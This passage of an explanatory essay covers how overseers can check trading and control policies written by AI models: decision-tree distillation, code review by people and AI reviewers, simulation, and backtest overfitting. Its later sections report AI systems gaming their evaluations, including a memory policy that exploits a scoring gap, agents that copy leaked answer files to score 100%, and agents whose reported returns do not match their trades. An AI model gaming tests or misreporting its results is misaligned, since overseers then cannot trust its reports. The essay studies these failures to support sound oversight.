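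A language model that writes the program directly needs no teacher. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch with an open-weight coding model on a maze with few walls, where an agent has to remember where it has been. After 21 rounds the system produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that solves mazes of any size, while conventionally trained networks mostly failed even on small ones. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares. Language models also tend to guess numerical settings poorly, so in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) the model writes the program's structure and a conventional optimiser tunes the numbers.

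A language model can also be the teacher. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a printable tree from a supervising model's answers. A rule takes over only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and cases where the model keeps contradicting the tree go back to the model. The model is consulted less often as the tree grows, but it still makes some decisions while the system runs, and those also need oversight.

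### A proof about the student doesn't cover the teacher

In the simplified Pong game, the counterexample that Z3 found applied to the tree and not to the original network. Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. The obvious response is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The network's faults then matter only if the tree has copied them.

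A firm that wants to keep the network because it performs better can't give that reply. Farooq and Iqbal examined how much their proofs about the trees implied about the original networks. In the worst case, each disagreement between network and tree could cause a collision, so the network's collision probability could exceed the tree's by the number of steps times the disagreement rate. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, that is 4.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. This is reassuring, but it is a test result and not a proof. Even the figure for the trees is an estimate, because it relies on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones behave.

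The gap also matters when people use a tree to explain a network's decisions. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that VIPER favours reward over faithful copying, and report that its explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time on one StarCraft II task. Their method adds a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. The penalty makes sense for explanation, but a student that will replace its teacher doesn't need to copy the teacher's bad decisions.

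### High agreement can hide a fatal mistake

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the student policy that agrees more often with its teacher performs worse. The teacher walks left along a corridor and, just before the end, turns down to collect a prize. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the teacher at every step except the turn, but it earns nothing. Another always walks right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it collects a prize nearly as large at the other end.

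Even an exact measurement of agreement may guarantee very little. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils policies into ordered lists of rules for problems small enough to count every state. It proves that the student loses at most

2 R ε / (1 − γ)²

in total reward, where R is the largest reward per step, ε is the disagreement rate and γ is the discount applied to each later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total reward can range from −100 to 100. A disagreement rate of 1% then gives a bound of 200, which is the whole range. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 2 would take a disagreement rate of 0.01%.

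The practical effect of a student's disagreements with its teacher depends on where they occur. A drone that disagrees with its teacher 2.1% of the time does so about four times in a 200-step episode. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements happened in crowded areas but only 7% happened close to another drone, which helps to explain why the collision rates were so similar. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), humanoid robot students distilled from separate acrobatic and self-protection policies partly learned how to protect the head in a fall, but not when to start. Extra training on the moments after an alarm cut one student's rate of head contact from 17.9% to 10.1%. A system that kept the switch between policies as an explicit rule could reduce the rate to 1.1%, but with fewer completed stunts.

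VIPER's weights partly address this problem by devoting more of the tree's limited size to states where mistakes matter most. They can't help with states that never come up in the simulator, and high reward doesn't rule out such states. None of the near-perfect cart-pole policies that König and colleagues tested was provably safe for 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. Their method can mistake a safe policy for an unsafe one, so some of these policies may stay safe for longer than it could prove. Even so, searching for every reachable failure addresses the problem more directly than raising average agreement from 98% to 99%.

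### Some trees are readable only by machines

Farooq and Iqbal's trees have between 1,800 and 4,200 comparisons for each drone. Any one decision takes at most 20 comparisons, so an investigator could retrace it after an accident, but nobody could reliably understand the whole policy by reading the tree. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of the tree that lead to collision-prone leaves. These parts have only 8 to 15 nodes, so a person can study a known danger closely, but the overseer still depends on the model checker for dangers that nobody thought to look for.

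Another option is to make the tree smaller. Ringer and Tokic remove rarely used branches and put them back if the average reward drops too far, because some of them turn out to be crucial. In one version of a lunar-landing task, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206. Several trees with around 120 leaves scored below 160, so the results are noisy and a smaller tree isn't reliably worse. However, because the method uses average reward to decide which branches to restore, it could easily leave out a branch that prevents one disaster in 10,000 runs. An overseer should therefore repeat every safety check after pruning.

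Developers can also limit a program's size from the start. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which generates programs for scheduling work, caps their depth at four because people struggle to understand large programs, although deeper ones can perform better.

### Students can inherit their teachers' faults

When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their cart-pole tree would bring the pole to rest, they found that neither the tree nor its teacher did so, because the reward had only required the pole not to fall. They replaced the teacher with a classical controller designed for stability and could then prove that a new three-node tree was stable near the upright position.

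Students sometimes do better than their teachers. In one of Ringer and Tokic's lunar-landing tasks, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, possibly because the tree was simpler and had not learned the network's quirks. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a similar result and offers several explanations, including that the teacher chose partly at random between similar actions while the students chose deterministically. But a student can score higher on average and still have inherited a particular fault from its teacher.

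A checkable form at least makes a fault easier to find and repair, as the extra comparison in the Pong tree shows. This works only if the check can reveal the fault. Suppose the trading firm's simulator always updates the reported position immediately. A student could perfectly copy a network trained in it and pass every check against the same simulator. If the firm's records then froze, the student would keep buying past its target, as the four-line rule does.

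## Reading the code before release

Reading the code is the easiest way to check a short policy. It needs no simulator, and the reader can raise questions that a simulator can't settle, such as whether the firm's records are reliable. But AI-written policies usually look sensible, so a reader who asks only whether the code makes sense will approve too many of them. A fixed list of questions helps prevent this.

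### A review procedure

The table lists seven things to check, with the answers for the four-line trading rule.

| What to check | Questions for the reader | The trading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their freshness | Where does each number come from, and how old can it be when the policy uses it? | The position comes from the firm's records, and nothing in the code checks its age |
| Units | Does each input arrive in the unit that the code assumes? | The code assumes single shares. If the records counted lots of 100, a holding of 250 shares would arrive as 2.5, and at a signal of 0.4 the rule would order 397.5 |
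| Branches never reached | Which branches can't run, and which never ran in a test? | The rule has no branches |
| Hidden state | What does the policy store between one decision and the next? | Nothing, so it takes no account of orders it has just sent |
| Behaviour at limits | What happens at the extreme values, and beyond them? | At a signal of 1 and a position of −1,000, it buys 2,000 shares. A faulty signal of 1.5 sets a target of 1,500 |
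| Missing data | What does the policy do when an input is absent? | Without a signal, the program stops with an error. If the records show a missing position as 0, the rule orders the whole target again |
| Changes since the last version | What is different, and does anything depend on the old behaviour? | This is the first version |

A reader can answer most of these questions from the code alone. For example, the purchase of 2,000 shares plainly breaks the 500-share order limit. The question about freshness is harder because the answer depends on the firm's record-keeping. The reader has to ask when the reported position was last accurate. Asking this can expose the repeated buying that occurs when the firm's records freeze. Checking the arithmetic would miss it, because the formula is right whenever the records are.

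One fix is to add a third input, the time of the last confirmed update, and order nothing when that update is too old. The time of the last change would not work, because a position that has stayed the same for an hour may still be correct.

Later versions need the same care. Suppose the overseer points out the order limit, and the author model adds two lines before the rule returns its order:

```python
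    if order > 500:
        order = 500
```

The change looks right and stops the rule from buying 600 shares. But a sale is a negative order, so the rule still sells 600 when the signal is −0.6 and it holds no shares. A reader who saw only the two new lines would also miss the older line that relies on the reported position. A short policy is worth rereading in full after every change.

### Predicting what a program will do

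To answer such questions, a reader has to work out behaviour from code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a benchmark called SPARC to test how well language models do this. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy is a Python program that can use the history of play to choose its next move. The model reads the program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the program to get the correct answer.

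Each program came in three versions: the unmasked original, a masked version with no comments and meaningless class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name was a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 87.6%, 88.0% and 84.2% on these versions, so it seems to have relied mainly on the programs' logic rather than their names. Reasoning step by step made a much larger difference for weaker models, raising Mistral Small's score on the original programs from 40.2% to 79.7%.

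A model that scores 88% still gets about 29 answers wrong, on a yes-or-no question about ten rounds against the simplest possible opponent. The strategies also come from a public research library, so they were not written to mislead an opponent. Models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices, though the scoring may explain part of this. A strategy that defects 5% of the time at random will cooperate in all ten rounds in about 60% of runs, so even a perfect reader's answer could differ from the result of a single run.

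Newer models would probably score higher, but for an overseer, running a program for ten rounds is easier and more reliable than predicting the result. Reading the code is more useful for noticing faults in situations nobody thought to test.

Experiments with people have mostly used decision trees. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which 15 people worked out what three cart-pole policies would do in five states each. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified neural network, and rated the tree and the list easier to understand. After seeing the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study reports times and ratings, so it is better evidence that people find trees easy to use than that they correctly predict what the trees will do.

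A tree can also be easy to follow without being meaningful. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) had 50 people infer the moves of a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One path selects action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these comparisons, but the features have no explicit meaning, so the reader can't judge whether feature 13 is out of date or in the wrong unit. The published drawings also show only three levels of each tree, while the performance figures describe the full trees, so an overseer needs to read the version that will run.

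### How many faults AI reviewers find

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

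| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 | 22 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 | 30 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 | 19 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 | 59 seconds |

Even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong changes. If one in six changes is wrong before review, reviewing with Opus at high effort raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. The gain is worth 12 cents, but a passing review is not enough to approve a change.

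The figures may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failed test checked something that the original request may not have required. The request clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the change wrong. An overseer should therefore read a reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. A clear specification would also help, because the reviewer would no longer have to guess whether a defect matters.

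In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found and confirmed in real projects, many of which predate AI coding. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source code within its first five comments. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. On a large company's private code, the reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%.

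Part of the reason is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times higher when it was visible there. The leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They also spent just 8% of their steps running code. The trading rule's fault is one of the difficult ones because it depends on a record-keeping system outside the program.

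Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewers found but not how often they raised false alarms. The newest evidence on false alarms is more favourable than earlier work. Sabry (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an experiment in which models had rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs when they had to explain and fix the code. With six newer reviewers and the original scoring, the rate was 20.3%. After correcting errors in the benchmark's labels, Sabry put it at 5.9%, compared with 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting, because 93.1% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests.

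### How people review AI-written code

People had caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' open-source collection before release, but the researchers assembled it that way, so the figure doesn't measure human skill. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, so combining both sets of findings would have caught 82.1% of the whole collection. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and models at spotting severe bugs. Combining human and AI review may be harder in practice. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved them no time.

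Believing that a model wrote the code seems to make reviewers slower but no more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, yet their eyes moved across the code in steps of similar length, which suggests that they read it no more closely. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the participants found.

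Reviewers' attention also seems to decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so improvements in the agents are unlikely to explain it. The study doesn't establish that the extra approvals were mistakes.

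As the volume of code grows, some of it gets no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human involvement in 84% of 33,596 changes by AI agents to popular projects, although people may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output. It kept up mainly by moving reviews to automated tools, and the remaining human reviews became less thorough. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted code with a subtle bug.

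An author model can produce dozens of drafts in an afternoon, so an overseer who reads them all may soon start skimming. It is better to use automatic checks to eliminate most drafts and carefully read only the few that might be released. The overseer can also plant faults in occasional drafts to measure how often reviewers notice them.

### What the author model's record adds

The finished code contains few of the author model's reasons for writing it that way. A fuller record would include the model's stated strategy, the drafts it rejected and the tests it ran. Some of this is easy to collect. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play games, each model described its strategy in ordinary language before turning it into Python.

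The record could expose the trading rule's fault. Suppose the stated strategy is to order the difference between the target and the current position. This assumes that the recorded position is current, which the code never checks. An earlier draft might have checked the age of the records, and the model might have dropped the check because it never improved the score. The test history might then show that the check never helped because the simulator's records were always up to date. The number of rejected drafts is also useful, because the best of 89 drafts probably owes some of its score to luck.

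The rule's orders depend on its code, and an explanation of its strategy can be wrong or leave out the case that matters. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a project written entirely by Claude and found that 91.1% of the model's explanations of how existing code worked were accurate, compared with 79.4% of its proposed design fixes. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy.

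Wrong explanations can do more harm than missing ones. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change stated what the condition was meant to do. People may make the same mistake. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, a Help Net Security article, reports an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who warn that reviewers tend to accept an agent's own account of its work. Their argument rests on methods from industrial safety and companies' public descriptions, not on an experiment. As a precaution, reviewers can read the code and write down what it will do before reading the explanation, then investigate any differences.

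The test history is stronger evidence, provided the overseer can rerun the tests. *Between the Commits* found that Claude introduced errors in 14.3% of the steps checked, and that Claude's own tests caught them before they entered the project. But a model that doesn't realise records can be late is unlikely to test for late records. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also point out that an agent's blind spots can persist in its tests.

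### Using a second model as the reviewer

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every version, and some companies already do this. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. It also reported that some people had started to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe. The reviewer and the writer were both part of the same model, Codex, so flaws in the code it writes may get past its own review.

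When the same model writes and reviews code, the overseer should at least start a new conversation for the review, because models are more lenient towards their own code in the conversation where they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the correctness of their own code in either the original conversation or a new one. In a new conversation, the models rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 99% of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because the models rated their incorrect solutions too highly. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

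Reviewing code in a new conversation doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge to recognize the error. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted faults in short functions and had models review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook errors every time, but it never noticed that a function for estimating interest rates used a standard formula rather than the one bond markets use.

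Zietsman then tested four AI reviewers from different companies on five specialised rules. Gemini found that a function had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, while the other three missed it in every run. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 of their attempts. Tests written in advance caught every fault, but this was easy because the person who wrote them already knew where the faults were. The experiments are too small to estimate detection rates, but they suggest that different models can share a blind spot.

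Yang and colleagues' larger benchmark also gives little support to mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the open-source bugs. Three combined reviews by that model caught 60.8%, and combined reviews by three different models caught 59.8%. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review.

Information from outside the code may help more. In an early run of one experiment, the functions contained comments that stated the specialised rules. Zietsman had to remove these comments because Claude could find the faults just by comparing them with the code. The fault in the trading rule would be much easier to find, even for the model that wrote the rule, if the people who run the firm's records noted that positions can be 30 seconds out of date.

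## Testing the policy in simulation

Simulation can expose faults that build up gradually, such as the trading rule's repeated buying, because it runs the policy through thousands of consecutive decisions in a model of the environment. Someone reading the policy usually considers one decision at a time and may miss such faults.

### Four kinds of test

A scenario test sets up one situation and checks the result. For the trading rule, an overseer might start with no shares, hold the signal at 0.4 and expect 400 shares within five seconds. Such tests are easy to understand and repeat, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of. Siboni and colleagues gave their author model feedback on eight steel-rolling jobs. They then tested the finished controllers on 81 jobs that varied the same four features one at a time, and on 42 that went outside those ranges or changed several at once.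 In the larger of their two pools, the controllers' ranking on the 81 jobs closely predicted their ranking on the 42 (correlation 0.94), though the best controller overall stalled on some of the new jobs.

In a randomised property test, a computer generates many inputs and checks a requirement on each one, so nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand. If it draws the signal and the position uniformly at random from their ranges, about 56% of the trading rule's orders break the 500-share limit, so the test finds the fault almost immediately. Rarer faults can go undetected. Siboni and colleagues tested each controller on 207 inputs, and their best controller passed them all but still violated a requirement on how the flattening should change with the slab's thickness.

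Stress tests expose a policy to harsh conditions, such as sudden price falls, missing data or late reports. When Siboni and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measurements, their selected controllers earned less reward but still finished every job. In finance, the quality of stress testing varies. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some invented stressful scenarios, some used past crises and some did both. The better firms quickly added each new crisis to their test data. Others tested too narrow a range of conditions, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the seller's tests.

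Historical replay, which traders call backtesting, runs the policy on recorded data. The data includes combinations of events that nobody would have invented, but it lacks any that haven't occurred. Recorded prices also don't react to the policy's orders. A rule that buys 10,000 shares in a replay pays the recorded price, although in a real market its buying might have pushed the price up. Replay can even remove the fault the overseer is looking for. If the firm filed each trade under the time it happened instead of the time the report arrived, the data won't show any reporting delays.

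### The trading rule with late reports

Suppose the signal stays at 1, so the target is 1,000 shares, and the firm starts with none. The market fills every order at once. If the records also update at once, the rule buys 1,000 shares at second 0 and orders nothing more. That order breaks the 500-share order limit, as a reader could already tell from the code, but the rule passes the position-limit and progress tests.

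Now suppose that each trade takes ten seconds to reach the firm's records:

| Second | Reported position | Order | Actual position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Buy 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | Buy 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 to 8 | 0 | Buy 1,000 each second | Rises from 3,000 to 9,000 |
| 9 | 0 | Buy 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | None | 10,000 |
| 11 | 2,000 | Sell 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 3,000 | Sell 2,000 | 7,000 |
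| 13 | 4,000 | Sell 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 14 | 5,000 | Sell 4,000 | 0 |

The rule buys 1,000 shares ten times, so the firm holds 10,000 instead of 1,000. The rule then sells too many, because reports of the earlier purchases keep arriving while the sales have not yet been reported. At second 14 the firm owns no shares, but the rule keeps selling. By second 23 the firm has sold 61,000 borrowed shares. The rule then starts buying again, and each swing is larger than the last.

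The overseer can use the same scenario to test fixes. Capping every purchase and sale at 500 shares slows the rule down, but the position still climbs to 5,500. A version that tracks orders that are still unreported and counts them as part of the position buys 1,000 shares once and stops.

### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that a policy fails in one run. The probability that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

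(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the policy could still fail 10 times in 10,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs. For the roughly 200 random inputs in the steel-rolling tests, the bound is 1.5%, so it isn't surprising that the tests missed a violation. If one run is a whole trading day, 3,000 runs cover about 12 years of trading, and the bound still allows a failure about every four years.

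This calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions that the policy will meet after release. If the policy is deterministic, replaying one day 3,000 times provides no more evidence than replaying it once. Three million clean runs in a simulator with instant reports don't show how the trading rule behaves when reports are late.

The overseer also has to settle on the policy before running the tests. A policy that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 runs in a row. If an author model submits 100 drafts with that failure rate, around five will pass by luck.

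### The best of many worthless rules

Luck distorts scores in the same way, and the effect is well understood in finance. Traders often compare rules by their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, and people usually state it for a year. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index had a ratio of 0.67 from 2022 to 2025, according to Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*

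A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected ratio of the best of N independent worthless rules:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The expected best ratio is 1.57 with 10 rules. With 1,000 rules it is about 3.2, nearly five times the index fund's ratio, although none of the rules has any value.

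More data reduces the problem slowly, because the expected maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent rules should expect the best to reach a ratio of 1 by luck. An author model can easily write more than that. Its drafts often resemble one another, so they count as fewer independent attempts, but it's hard to tell how many fewer.

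*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in simulated markets with nothing to predict. The more rules the search tried, the better the chosen rule performed on the data used to choose it. On separate data, the chosen rule's average result stayed at chance level, however many rules the search tried.

### Correcting for the size of the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of attempts and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The correction starts by calculating the ratio that the luckiest worthless rule would be expected to reach:

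SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))]

N is the number of rules tried and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The next step measures how far the winner's ratio, SR, lies above that threshold:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

T is the number of returns, and both ratios are for a single period, such as a day, instead of a year. The skewness γ₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is high when extreme returns are frequent. Negative skewness or high kurtosis makes the winner's ratio less certain. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

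Suppose a rule has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.3 over one year of normally distributed daily returns. The formula gives more than 0.999 if it was the only rule anyone tried, but 0.52 if it was the best of 1,000 rules whose annual ratios had a variance of 1. The backtest is the same in both cases, so the overseer can't tell them apart without a complete record of the search.

Gencay built a system that keeps this record automatically. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, composed 100 trading strategies from approved building blocks, and the software logged 102 trials in all. On data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, and the corrected score was 0.86, short of the 0.95 needed to pass. On withheld data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding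 the stocks. A repeat with Claude Sonnet 5 also produced no strategy that passed.

The correction can also reject good rules. Gencay points out that a rule with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before the evidence is convincing by conventional standards. In five shorter searches, every winning strategy made money in the withheld years, yet none passed. A failed test therefore means only that the evidence is too weak to approve the rule.

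The corrected score also can't detect a backtest that uses information from the future. Gencay planted a strategy that received the next day's returns. Its ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the withheld one, and its corrected score was a perfect 1.00. His system prevents this by letting the model choose only from inputs that were available at the time of each decision.

### Withholding data until the end

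A more direct check is to withhold some data from the entire search and run only the final policy on it. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a system that allows one such run per candidate. The software writes a permanent record before it opens the withheld data, so a run that crashes still counts. Without such a rule, someone could keep revising a failed policy until it passed, and the withheld data would become part of the search.

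In one of these searches, a language model proposed trading a combination of same-day options on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the data used for discovery, 3.34 in a further validation period, and 0.26 in the final six months. The rule still made a small profit in those six months, but its average profit per trade fell by about 90%. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months can easily be off by 1.4 in either direction, so the true value may be well above 0.26, though a value near 3 looks unlikely.

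*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that pick Chinese stocks. Each model could test up to five drafts on data from 2022 and 2023, then had to submit one for a single run on 2024. Across 38 combinations of model and effort setting, 13 programs made money and one beat the market, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. The market figure leaves out trading costs, which puts the programs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Revision raised the average score by 10.4 points on 2022 and 2023 but by only 5.7 points on 2024, so about half of the apparent improvement did not carry over.

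### When the author model has already read about the test years

The author model's training data may include 2024 even if the search excludes it. A model trained on reports that a chipmaker's shares rose in 2023 can write a rule that favours similar companies. That rule will do well in a replay of 2023, even though its code contains no dates and uses no future prices.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in five trading agents that used GPT-4o to make decisions live. They compared two six-month periods in which the market rose by nearly the same amount, one in 2021 and one in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. In a separate quiz on past prices and market events, GPT-4o and two other models scored above 85%.

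*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) cautions that such a drop doesn't by itself prove that a model relied on memory, because market conditions also change between periods. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models from the same family, trained with and without later text, on the same news. The size of the leak varied widely between families. Later text raised the Sharpe ratio of one family's trading signals from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, but a third family showed no such gain.

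In both experiments, the models judged news or traded directly, so they could draw on their memory at every decision. A fixed rule can hold less of what a model remembers, and there is less evidence on how much it retains. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write strategy code for Apple and Tesla shares, then altered the market data. With the simplest method, 62% of decisions for Apple and 67% for Tesla stayed the same. When the system also extracted market information, searched for better code and selected strategies that responded to altered data, these figures fell to 31% and 34%. The drop suggests that the simplest method's strategies depended partly on remembered patterns. But a sound rule can also ignore some changes in the data, so an unchanged decision is only weak evidence of memory.

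The nine models that Qian and colleagues tested are recent enough that their training data probably all covered 2024. Any knowledge of that year did not help them much, since only one program beat the market in 2024. Such knowledge might help in other settings, so the safest test uses data from after the author model's training ended. With a new model, there may be only a few months of such data. The firm could instead use an author model trained only on older text, like the *DatedGPT* models, and test its rules on the years that follow, though such a model may write worse code.

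### When the policy exploits the test

An author model that searches for high scores can also find mistakes in the scoring. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for policies that manage a language model's working memory. Each policy had to choose a limited number of items to keep, but the evaluation software never checked how many it kept. The search produced a policy that scored well by keeping everything. The researchers discovered this when they inspected the items it had selected. A second winning policy exploited the same gap, so they discarded it and reported one from 191 rounds earlier.

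*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measures how much an exploit can inflate a score. AI agents asked to analyse contracts found files from earlier tests in their workspace, including the expected answers. They copied the answers and scored 100% (47 out of 47). With the files and all tools removed, the score was 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, the score was always 100% with the files, and ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% without the files or tools. Some of the difference may come from losing the tools. An author model that can open the folder with its test scenarios has the same opportunity to cheat, though the agents in this study were not writing policies.

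It's unclear how often models exploit the simulator when they write policies in ordinary use. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, saw no exploits in normal runs. But when he asked a model to attack the simulator, it wrote policies that passed the code checks and raised the reward up to 59-fold.

An author model's report can also be wrong without any exploit. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents were used to find market data, build a backtest and report the results to a simulated investor. In 14 of 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted, kept to the permitted data and used no information from the future. The list of trades didn't reproduce the agent's reported returns in any of these 14 sessions. An overseer should therefore recompute the results from the individual trades, using software that the author model can't change.

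Developers can also look for exploits during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate AI session inspects each candidate program after scoring. If the session finds that a program exploits the test, the system stops basing new drafts on that program. Otherwise, most later drafts would copy the exploit, because exploits usually outscore legitimate programs. The inspecting session can still miss exploits, just as AI reviewers miss bugs.

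Testing on withheld scenarios reveals policies that work only on the scenarios used in the search, including policies with copied answers. It doesn't help when the fault is in the simulator or the scoring software. A memory policy that keeps everything will also keep everything in new scenarios, and Gencay's planted strategy scored even higher in the withheld years.

For these faults, the overseer needs an independent simulator, preferably written by people who have not seen the original code. If the two simulators give different results for a policy, at least one is wrong, and someone can find out why. But the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both simulators share. For example, two programmers who know little about the firm's records might both assume that reports arrive immediately. Small live trials can reveal such a mistake, but the firm's logs may already show how long each report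 took to arrive. Both simulators can then draw their delays from those times, including the ones from the firm's worst days.

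## Proving properties of the policy

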